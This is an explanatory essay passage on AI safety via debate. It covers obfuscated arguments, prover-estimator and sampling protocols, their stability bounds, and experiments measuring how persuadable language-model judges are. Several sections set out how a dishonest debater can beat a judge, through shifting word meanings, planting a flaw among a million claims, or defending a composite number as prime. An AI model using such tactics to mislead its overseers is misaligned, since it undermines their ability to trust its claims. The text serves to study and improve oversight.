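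When the judge reads so few bits, each one matters more, and a person may misread one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes when checking, depending on her effort, expertise and fatigue and on how demanding the check is. In their setting, one AI system defends a claim and nobody opposes it. Suppose the system says that a conference schedule meets all 300 requirements, when in fact it breaks one. An organiser who picks a requirement at random each time needs about 900 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding the problem. If she wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of every 1,000, a perfect schedule passes all 900 checks only 41 percent of the time. In a debate, an opposing system could name the broken requirement, and she would need to check only that one.

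Zhang and colleagues also observe that formal analyses of debate define correctness by human judgment, so within the theory the judge cannot be wrong about the final question. Doubly-efficient debate gives the answer a person would have reached by checking every step, even if she would have made mistakes in doing so.

The debaters' advantage may come from knowledge rather than computing power. Lechner and colleagues argue that even very capable AI systems are unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and that their advantage over people probably lies in what they have learned about the world. That would make them more like a sender with private facts than one who can search further. A debate can use such facts only if the debaters can show the judge evidence for them. As Irving and colleagues point out, debating whether a coin came up heads is no use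 if nobody ever reveals the coin.

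## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out her whole argument. In the debate about primes below 1,024 she doesn't have to, because the debaters settle the question by following one branch of the argument. But Bob has to know which half contains the mistake. When researchers at OpenAI set up debates between people in 2019 and 2020, they found that an honest debater can be sure that his opponent's argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. They called such arguments obfuscated.

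### Debates about physics

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between two people who understood a physics problem, in front of a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means available. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful thought but little calculation. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

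At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, in turns of up to 350 characters. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably get the answer right. Over the following year the researchers added a rule for each trick they found.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule the researchers added |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions about the weak parts of the argument | Debaters list separate claims, and each new round is about one disputed claim |
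| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of a word between rounds | Debaters can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later rounds |
| Returned to the same question over and over | A debater pays part of his score to choose the next claim |
| Overstated probabilities, such as 99.99 percent instead of 98 | The scoring rewards accurate probabilities |

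The iceberg debates led to the third rule, cross-examination. A dishonest debater said that "the iceberg" sinks lower once the air escapes, and switched between using the phrase for the ice alone and for the ice plus the air, depending on which helped in the current round. Because a person can't be copied, the debaters could go back to the earlier round and replay the debate from there if an answer under cross-examination surprised the opponent.

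None of this helps an honest debater who doesn't know which claim to attack. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side argued that without friction both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet goes farther. Barnes was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

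By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought a dishonest debater could construct an argument whose flaw neither debater could find for every physics question they had been studying (*Debate update*). They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree in which every claim rests on the claims below it, and they saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every claim.

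This evidence is suggestive but thin. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2021), Barnes said that the researchers had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes adds that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving replies that later experiments have lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. So nobody has a good estimate of how often the problem would arise in practice.

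### Defending a composite number as prime

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out the clearest example in full. Let N be the product of two secret random primes of about 309 digits each. Alice claims that N is prime.

Both debaters can easily discover that she is wrong by running the Miller–Rabin test. It builds on the fact that if N is prime, then for any whole number a from 1 to N − 1, dividing aᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this check for most values of a, so the full test adds another condition. A random a then detects an odd composite number at least three times out of four, and the probability that 20 random values all miss it is less than one in a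 trillion.

Alice argues that N is prime without mentioning the test. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. If all ten claims were true, N would be prime. In fact, N is the product of two primes, and the smaller one lies in one of the ranges, so nine claims are true and one is false. Bob picks a range to challenge, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each, and they repeat this until the remaining range is small enough for the judge to check by division.

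Bob can't reliably choose the range that contains the factor, because a method for doing so would lead him to the factor after about 300 rounds, and he can't factor a 617-digit N. If N were 39888977, he could find the factor 5683 by trial division, choose the right range every time, and win. With the 617-digit N, he has to guess. If the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges, as far as either debater can tell, the probability that he is still on the false branch after d rounds is 10⁻ᵈ, or one in a million after six rounds. Once he leaves the false branch, everything Alice says is true, and the judge rules for her.

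The rules at the time told the judge to accept an argument if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. She would therefore believe something that both debaters knew was false.

### One false claim among a million

Alice can do the same thing without large primes. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that needs only statements whose truth is uncertain. To defend a false answer F, she picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims

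1. A,
2. if A, then F.

If A is false, claim 1 is wrong. If A is true, claim 2 is wrong, because F is false. Bob knows that exactly one of them is wrong but doesn't know which. If he challenges claim 1, Alice picks another uncertain statement B and defends A by claiming "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". When A is true, both claims are true. When A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. She can split claim 2 in the same way. Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims, so after 20 rounds there are about a million, and only one is false. In a physics debate, she would also choose statements that sound like an honest debater's.

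Even the prime-counting debate becomes vulnerable when the numbers are too large to count. Barnes and colleagues describe a version in which both debaters know the correct total but can only estimate the count in any part of the range until the parts become small. Alice overstates the total by 8. She estimates the count in each half, adds 4 to both estimates, and presents the results as exact. Bob has no reason to suspect one half more than the other, so he picks one at random, and the excess in the range he is checking falls from 8 to about 4. After 20 halvings there are about a million small ranges. If Alice's estimates are good, she has miscounted only about eight of them, and the chance that Bob has reached one is about 1 in 130,000.

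### A flaw its maker cannot find

Alice can split a range into ten with a few additions, but refuting her requires factoring N. She needs no more computing power than Bob, and her whole advantage is that this argument is much easier to make than to refute.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. A seller who plants a dense subgraph in his products must know where it is to profit from it. Alice is more like the programmer in Brown-Cohen and Irving's example who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer may not know any better than a reviewer where they are.

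Some defences against planted secrets give Bob access to what Alice knows, so they don't help when Alice doesn't know the flaw either. If she had multiplied the two primes herself, Bob might find them in her activations, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, but her activations contain no factors if somebody else chose N. When a reader asked about flaws that Alice can locate and Bob can't, Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and similar abilities, and that this would fail if Alice were a much stronger model. Bob still loses to an obfuscated argument when that assumption holds, because neither of them can find the flaw.

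### Rejecting whatever the opponent calls obfuscated

The judge could reject an argument whenever the opponent says it contains a flaw he can't find. She would then never accept Alice's claim that N is prime. Barnes pointed out in 2025 that this makes debate sound but incomplete, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument.

When Bob argues that N is composite, for example, he reports the result of the Miller–Rabin test and proves that the test is reliable. Alice can reply that his proof must contain a mistake, though she doesn't know where. Barnes and Christiano don't think this reply would work. The proof is short, and a competent mathematician can check each lemma quickly, so Alice should be able to point to any mistake. There is no similar reason to expect Bob to find a factor of N. But the judge has to recognize this difference, and in an unfamiliar subject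 she may not. Barnes told Filan that she might notice a fishy argument in mechanics but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

True arguments can also be long and fragile. One of the honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. If a true argument depends on 50 independent claims and the honest debater says each is 99.9 percent likely to be true, the whole argument is 95 percent likely to hold. If the opponent says each is 98 percent likely, that falls to 36 percent. A lay judge would have to decide between 99.9 and 98 percent on a technical point.

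Checking a sample of an argument's steps doesn't help the receiver much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and she thinks it equally likely that all are correct or that exactly one is wrong. If she checks 100 random steps and finds no mistake, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50 to about 53 percent. Li and colleagues give an example in which Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support a claim. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, so Bob has to check all 50.

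An honest debater can't always avoid this by finding a simpler argument. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Their confidence may come from experience, and an argument a layperson could follow might look nothing like their reasoning. An AI system may similarly rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system would have to report how well it did on each part of the training data, which the system probably has no record of.

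One suggestion from readers of *Debate update* was for the honest debater to start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert would struggle to justify their reasons to the judge. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to prove it.

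The other proposal was for both debaters to write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. If the debaters run in polynomial time, it limits debate to MA, the class of problems for which a polynomial-time judge can check a written proof using random numbers. Most theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE, the class covered by the 2018 theorem.

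### Questions with a planted answer

Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but Alice can keep to hers by saying that each range Bob asks about contains no factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a stronger form of questioning, which tests whether she could know what she claims. Bob multiplies two large primes of his choice, shows the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate, and asks whether there is a factor in a range where he knows there is one. If the copy says no, Bob reveals the factor, which shows the judge that Alice makes such claims without being able to tell whether they are true.

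This works only if Alice cannot distinguish Bob's test from a genuine question. If he picks his primes slightly differently from whoever made N, she may notice, and admit ignorance only when he is testing her. A commenter on the post asks why she couldn't answer "I don't know" to every test. The reply is that this would count against her only if the judge had reason to think the test was as hard as the original problem, and that nobody has found a useful way to formalise that comparison.

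To test Alice, Bob also has to make up a question whose answer he knows, and sometimes he can't. Say the debate is about whether any string, when added to a given text, makes a cryptographic hash function output only zeros. Bob would need a text and a string that do this, and finding even one such pair is infeasible. If the debate could be about any output instead of only zeros, he could choose the text and string first, compute the output, and test Alice with the result. In a physics debate, he would have to invent an argument that has a flaw he knows about and that Alice would mistake for one of her own, and the post offers no general way to do that. Later protocols instead restrict how fragile Alice's arguments can be.

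## Debate rules that protect an honest debater from such arguments

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to name the false sub-claim. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to estimate the probability that each sub-claim is true, so he can admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced the protocol with Georgios Piliouras in June 2025, and they revised the proofs in July 2026.

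### Betting on Bob's errors

Alice first says whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob gives a probability that it is true. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims and combines them by an agreed rule, for example that all of them must be true, or a majority.
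3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, which may depend on the answers to the earlier ones.
4. A trusted random source draws answers with those probabilities, and the rule combines them into 1 (true) or 0 (false). If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's probability for the current claim. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
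5. She picks a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the judge answers the remaining claim herself, and her answer replaces the random one. Bob loses whatever Alice earns, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. Alice also gets a small opening reward if an answer drawn with Bob's first probability matches her own.

Suppose the claim is true if at least two of three sub-claims are true. All three are true, and the judge can check each of them directly. The stakes are 4/9 for the opening reward, 2/3 for the round with the split and 1 for the last round. If both debaters are honest, Alice gets 4/9. Suppose instead that Bob lies and gives the claim a probability of 0. Alice loses the opening reward and says "too low". If Bob then tells the truth about the sub-claims, the combined answer is 1, and Alice earns 2/3. He can avoid that loss by lying again and saying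 that exactly one sub-claim is true and is equally likely to be any of the three. But the judge then finds that the sub-claim Alice picked is true, although Bob gave it a probability of 1/3, so Alice earns 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Either way, Bob loses 2/3 by lying, compared with 4/9 if he is honest.

In the obfuscated case, by contrast, suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims that must all be true, as she did with the ranges in the factoring example. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each sub-claim a 1/10 chance of being false. To keep these answers consistent, he gives the first sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true, the second 8/9 if the first is true, and so on, until the tenth is certainly false if the other nine are true. The probability that all ten are true is then 0, which matches his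 answer for the main claim, so the split doesn't help Alice. If he treated the sub-claims as independent, that probability would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and Alice could exploit the contradiction.

If the judge now checks a sub-claim that Bob put at 90 percent, Alice averages zero whether she says "too low" or "too high". With "too low", for example, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. If she splits the sub-claim into ten again, Bob gives each part a 1/100 chance of being false, and after d rounds his estimate for a true sub-claim is off by only 10⁻ᵈ. Alice would have won almost all of these debates under the earlier rules, but under these rules she would have done better to admit that the claim was false and collect the opening reward.

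### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

Bob breaks even in this example because Alice knows no more than he does about where the flaw is. If she had noticed that the first sub-claim is always true, she could pick it every time, say "too low" and gain 0.1. Bob's probabilities can therefore be far from the truth, as long as Alice's strategy cannot predict their errors.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define such a standard for programs that predict, for example, whether a patient will survive for five years. The program gives each case i a probability pᵢ. Let oᵢ be the real outcome, and let õᵢ be a simulated one that equals 1 with probability pᵢ. The program is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test A in the class satisfies

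| Pr[A(i, oᵢ) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õᵢ) = 1] | ≤ ε.

Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive, the other half certain to die, and no feasible test can tell them apart. A program that gives every patient a 50 percent chance of survival then meets the standard, although it is wrong about every patient's true chances. The polynomial-time receiver who valued every asset at even odds was in the same position.

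In that example, a dishonest sender produced strings that an honest receiver could not tell from random ones. Prover-estimator debate reverses the roles, so honest Bob produces estimates that dishonest Alice can't tell from the truth. The argument that used the receiver's payoff as a test now protects Bob. Alice's reward can serve as a test because it depends only on the claims, Bob's probabilities, the drawn answers and her own choices. If Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth up to a small δ, her average reward from predicting his errors is less than 2δ in each round, because a larger reward would distinguish his probabilities from the truth.

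How large Bob's program must be depends on what Alice can see of it. Dwork and colleagues consider tests that use only outcomes, tests that also use the program's predictions for those cases, tests that can query the program on other cases, and tests that use its code. For tests of size s in either of the first two groups, a program of size on the order of s/ε² is enough. If a test can query m further predictions, the size in their construction rises to s · m^O(1/ε²), so with ε = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 100. They also show that, under plausible assumptions, programs that withstand these more intrusive tests cannot always be small. The debate proof needs only a program that withstands tests in the first two groups, because Alice sees only Bob's probabilities for the claims under debate. The proof would not cover an Alice who could run Bob's program on other claims before choosing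 where to attack.

### A strategy that exists but that nobody can calculate

The proof fixes Alice's strategy and builds Bob's by correcting his errors one at a time. For a single yes-or-no claim, start him at 50 percent on every question. If some test based on Alice's strategy can tell his probabilities h from the true answers t with an advantage of at least δ, the test gives a direction f(x), between −1 and 1, in which to move his probability on each question x. Move it by δf. The average squared error changes to

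E[(t − h − δf)²] = E[(t − h)²] − 2δE[f(t − h)] + δ²E[f²] ≤ E[(t − h)²] − δ²,

because E[f(t − h)] is at least δ. The squared error starts at ¼ and cannot fall below zero, so this can happen at most 1/(4δ²) times, or 25 times if δ = 0.1. After that, no such test works. The full proof applies a version of this method, online gradient descent, to every combination of answers to the q sub-claims.

Bob's finished strategy is a short list of corrections, each of which calls Alice's strategy. Finding a correction requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which nobody can feasibly compute. The proof therefore shows that a small program for Bob exists but does not give a feasible way to write it. Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that training will find such a program.

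The theorem says that for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

Pr[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where d is the number of splits, η is as small as we like, and ρ measures how fragile an argument Alice may use. An honest Alice with a stable argument for every question gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has. An Alice who lies on a tenth of the questions therefore gives up about a tenth of that reward. Bob needs a circuit of size

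O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question and each gate may call Alice's strategy.

So Bob needs more computation than Alice. His resources are comparable to hers in the sense that, for fixed q, d and η, his requirement grows only in proportion to n, but the other factors can be enormous. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the honest reward is 1/256. If η is a tenth of that and q = 10, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ times n, ignoring constant factors. Bob also has to write down a probability for every combination of answers, which contributes a factor of 2^(3q). With q = 99, that factor alone is about 10⁸⁹. These are upper bounds, and a trained network might do well with far less, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

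In practice, Bob must also know what Alice knows, because he builds his strategy out of hers, and the judge's answers must be consistent with one another. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagines people who find any positively worded claim probable. Alice could then word the sub-claims so that the judge's answers contradict one another, and Bob would lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by contradicting himself. Irving replies that this is a big issue but that other rules may partly address it.

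Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters this way on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear improvement. The prover hardly changed during training, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But because the models were small and the prover changed so little, the cause could instead be a lack of capability or training. The result is evidence about how easy it is to train a good Bob, but the experiment did not test obfuscated arguments, so it doesn't show whether he would resist them.

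### How far a lie can spread

A dishonest Bob can use the same defence as an honest one. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 true sub-claims. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that exactly one sub-claim is false, with a 1 percent chance for each. His estimates are consistent, and each sub-claim's probability is off by only 1 percentage point, so Alice can gain very little by attacking any of them. The rules can't forbid this defence, because honest Bob did the same when Alice hid a flaw, so they restrict Alice's arguments instead.

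An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims always produce an error of at most ρε in the probability they imply for the main claim. The argument that needs 100 true sub-claims has ρ = 100. An argument that needs only a majority can have a much lower ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn it, Bob must say that at least a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, are wrongly counted as support. If he spreads this error evenly over the supporting studies, his probability for each is off by ¼. A complete lie about the claim therefore requires an error of at least ¼ on some study, so ρ = 4. The stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ in each round because Bob can shrink his error by that factor.

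The 2025 version's definition of stability instead required each of Bob's probabilities to be close to the truth whatever the earlier answers were. It also required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank on their way up to the main claim. Barnes objected that this excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The definition also left out errors that coincide. For example, suppose the main claim depends on three true sub-claims, of which two must hold. If Bob gives each an independent 10 percent chance of being false, the main claim is false with probability 2.8 percent. But if he says that two of the three are false together in 15 percent of cases, the main claim is false with probability 15 percent, even though each sub-claim still has only a 10 percent chance of being false. The revised proofs allow for this by using only the overall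 probability of each sub-claim and letting ρ exceed 1. In this example ρ is 1.5, and it can't be below 1 for any argument that a wrong sub-claim could overturn.

This change makes an earlier result less reassuring. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that an argument can be made stable if every human judgment in it has enough independent evidence behind it. That works if errors are independent. Suppose an argument needs 100 steps, and each step holds if at least two of its three pieces of evidence do. Under the revised definition, Bob can say that one unknown step fails because two of its pieces are false. Each piece then has only a 1 in 150 chance of being false, so ρ is 150, which is worse than the 100 it would be with one piece of evidence per step.

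### Sampling a sub-claim

A later protocol, which Li and colleagues designed, covers the same kind of argument and replaces Bob's probability estimates with a random choice. Everyone agrees in advance on a limit for ρ, a number of rounds d and a rule for combining sub-claims. In each round:

- Alice splits the current claim and states an answer to every sub-claim. Combined by the rule, they must give the answer she is defending.
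- Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses at once.
- Otherwise he draws one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support a false claim, checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the mistake. If she says that 66 papers support it, at least 17 of them must be bad, so a random check finds a bad one at least about 26 percent of the time. The table shows how ρ falls as the majority grows.

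| Supporting papers out of 99 | Bad papers needed to overturn the majority | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

For other rules Bob needs a calculation. He gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, so that

Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the verdict,

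and he makes the total weight as small as possible. That smallest total is ρ, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 on each is best, for a total of 66/17.

The best weights can be unequal. Suppose a drug works if the trial data are genuine and at least two of three laboratories have replicated the result, and Alice says that all four sub-claims are true. Reversing the sub-claim about the data, or those about any two laboratories, overturns the verdict. Bob puts weight 1 on the data and ½ on each laboratory, which gives ρ = 2.5. He questions one sub-claim, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, so he questions the data 40 percent of the time and each laboratory 20 percent. He therefore has a 40 percent chance of finding out if the data are fake, and the same chance of finding a failed replication if two laboratories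 failed to replicate the result.

The proof of soundness is short. If Alice is defending a wrong answer, some of her answers to the sub-claims must be wrong, and correcting all of them would overturn her verdict, so the wrong ones have a total weight of at least 1. The weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob draws a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds in every round, so Alice loses the debate with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

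With three rounds of 99 sub-claims each, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final questions. If ρ is at most 4, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates raise that to 95 percent, and each needs only one answer from the judge. If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice never loses, so one loss proves that she was wrong. Real judges make mistakes, however, and if the judge wrongly rejects one true answer in a thousand, an honest Alice has only an 83 percent chance of getting through 190 debates without a loss. A developer could instead compare loss rates, which would be about 0.1 percent for this honest Alice and at least 1.6 percent for a liar, provided the judge makes no mistakes in the liar's favour.

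### What Bob needs against an unbounded Alice

The soundness proof holds however much computing power Alice has, and Bob's work does not grow with it. He needs only to understand how the verdict depends on the sub-claims, without deciding which of them are false or predicting what she knows. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, he needs a program that calls hers many times, and he loses if she knows things he doesn't.

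Bob's calculation may still be hard. It has one unknown for each sub-claim, but it may have a constraint for nearly every set of sub-claims, and there are about a million sets when the number of sub-claims, q, is 20. If the rule is a majority vote, Bob can count instead, but if the rule is complicated and q is large, the weights might be hard to find. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that all parties accept at the start.

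He also needs random numbers that Alice can't predict, as the judge does in sum-check. If she knew which paper he would draw, she could put her false answers elsewhere. So she has to state all her answers before he draws.

The judge must still recognise whether a split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims settle the claim, and she must answer the final question correctly. If Alice has unlimited computing power, she could still search for claims on which the judge makes mistakes.

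Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, so neither debater can do better by lying, whatever the other does. An honest Alice wins every debate about a true claim if she can find stable splits and answer all the sub-claims (3 × 99 = 297 in the example). Bob follows the same sampling rule against every Alice, whereas in the older prover-estimator debate a developer has to keep retraining him as she changes. The new guarantee applies to each question separately, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over a range of questions. Li and colleagues expect training to be easier and more stable with dominant strategies, though they report no experiments.

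### Why other rules cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats the human-judgment oracle as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments. They consider a checker who sees Alice's entire argument, may talk to her as much as he likes, and asks the oracle m questions. If every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then reversing the human answers to some set of final questions, and no others, would change the correct verdict. The checker asks a question from that set with probability at most m/ρᵈ, so he would usually see no difference.

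To be right with probability 95 percent in both cases, he needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the minimum is 58 questions, while the protocol uses about 190. If each majority is 50 out of 99, the minimum is 112,500. The theorem assumes that all the final questions are different, because when the same question appears many times in an argument, one answer is enough.

This limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate. The judge has to give only one answer, but Bob has to find the false step himself, and his questions also count toward the theorem's bound. A better protocol would have to use something the theorem leaves out. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might exploit his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or limits on what she can compute. Another option would be to look inside the black box, as sum-check does with its formula, but nobody has a formula for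 human judgment.

Removing the second debater does not solve the problem either. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs protocols in which a single prover convinces a verifier who can consult an oracle. In the main setting, the computation must be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check a sample whose size is roughly proportional to 1/ε, with further factors if later questions depend on earlier answers. If the result depends on every answer, she has to check them all. In the example with 66 supporting papers, 16 of the 99 answers can change without overturning the majority. Spreading weight equally over all 99 papers gives a total of 5.8, compared with 3.9 for Bob's better choice. One version of the protocol is sound even against an unbounded prover. The main advantage of debate here is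 that Alice can make up the argument as she goes, whereas these protocols need a description of the whole computation at the start.

### True arguments that the rules reject

These protocols protect the judge from obfuscated arguments by not rewarding fragile arguments, even correct ones. If Alice says that N is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor, her argument has ρ = 10. With a limit of 4, she loses immediately, whether or not N is prime. This keeps the judge from being misled if she is lying, but it leaves the judge uninformed if she is telling the truth and has no argument that is less fragile.

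Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this trade-off because their protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Barnes replies that completeness was always the hard part, and that the protocol does not solve her original examples. She had hoped for a way to recognise long, fragile arguments whose authors could quickly find any flaw in them. Neither protocol is designed to do this, because both are based on how the sub-claims combine rather than on what the debaters understand.

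Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for questions of human judgment, and I agree for some questions. A conclusion that depends on whether one doubtful paper among 50 is sound deserves suspicion even if nobody is lying. But some knowledge may have no short, stable argument behind it. Barnes gives the example of AI systems that learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated text. Jacob Pfau suggests testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when they have seen the proof and the judge has not. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

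Mathematical proofs fare worst under a limit on ρ, because they need every step. If a proof has 1,000 steps and Alice splits it into ten parts at each of three levels, ρᵈ is 10³ = 1,000, so sampling saves no work over checking every step. Alice can instead take the steps out of the debate by writing the proof in a formal language. A proof checker can then verify all 1,000 steps without human judgment, and the theorem enters the debate as a single sub-claim. The judge only has to decide whether the formal statement means what Alice says it means.

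## Measurements with language models and human judges

The debate rules in the last section protect a judge when the honest debater plays well. Real debaters may play badly, so we need experiments to find out whether a more capable sender misleads anyone in practice. The natural baseline is the judge's accuracy when she decides alone. If her accuracy falls below that after she hears the sender, he has misled her, and if it stays the same, he has left her no better informed.

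None of the experiments below uses cryptography to hide information. The judges mostly err because the researchers withhold a text or because the judges reason poorly. More reading or thought could correct many of these errors, but it would not help a judge factor a 617-digit number. The results are therefore evidence about persuasion and search, not about planted secrets. They also depend on whether a stronger liar faces no opponent, a weaker one or an equally strong one.

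### Uneven advocates before the same judge

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, first released in April 2026) tested whether a better advocate wins more often whichever side it argues. The study used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, so competent lawyers could defend either answer. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Ten pairs of AI judges then decided the cases after reading one argument per side, always from different advocates. In each pair, one version reasoned more than the other. The study assigned advocates to sides at random, so if a judge ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time.

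Every judge favoured some advocates over others. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 70 percent of the time on average, and 63 to 91 percent in the most unequal pairing. The averages are slightly inflated because they count any departure from 50 percent as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge choosing at random would average about 54 percent.

Larger models and models that reasoned more were not consistently harder to persuade here, although earlier experiments, mostly with one persuader and no opponent, had found that they were. The judge least affected by the advocates was GPT-5 nano, a small model, with reasoning set to the minimum. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters was less persuadable than Qwen3 with 32 billion. More reasoning made the large closed models less persuadable in five of six comparisons but made the small closed ones equally or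 more persuadable, although only one of the differences was statistically significant.

Suttle and Lillis suggest that a judge must be able to assess rival arguments before the better one can persuade it. If a judge can't do this, both advocates win about equally often, which looks like independent judgment. To check, they asked each judge to decide the cases without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite verdict, written by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate. They also swapped the order of the two sides in some of the original trials. The table shows five of the judges.

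| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdicts that flipped after a one-sided argument | Verdicts that flipped when the sides swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 11% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 82% | 27% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% | 58% |

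GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 nano have similar results in the first column, but GPT-5.1 mostly kept to its own view, while GPT-5 nano accepted almost any argument presented alone and often changed its verdict when the order of the arguments changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the judge in the table most exposed to persuasion. It seems able to recognise the better argument but has no firm view of its own. The small Qwen3 model fits the explanation less well because it had a consistent preference in 60 to 73 percent of the cases, so it was not simply guessing.

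*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) offers some independent support. Seven judges ranked the same four debaters, and six produced the same order. The seventh and weakest, Mistral 7B, could not tell the debaters apart.

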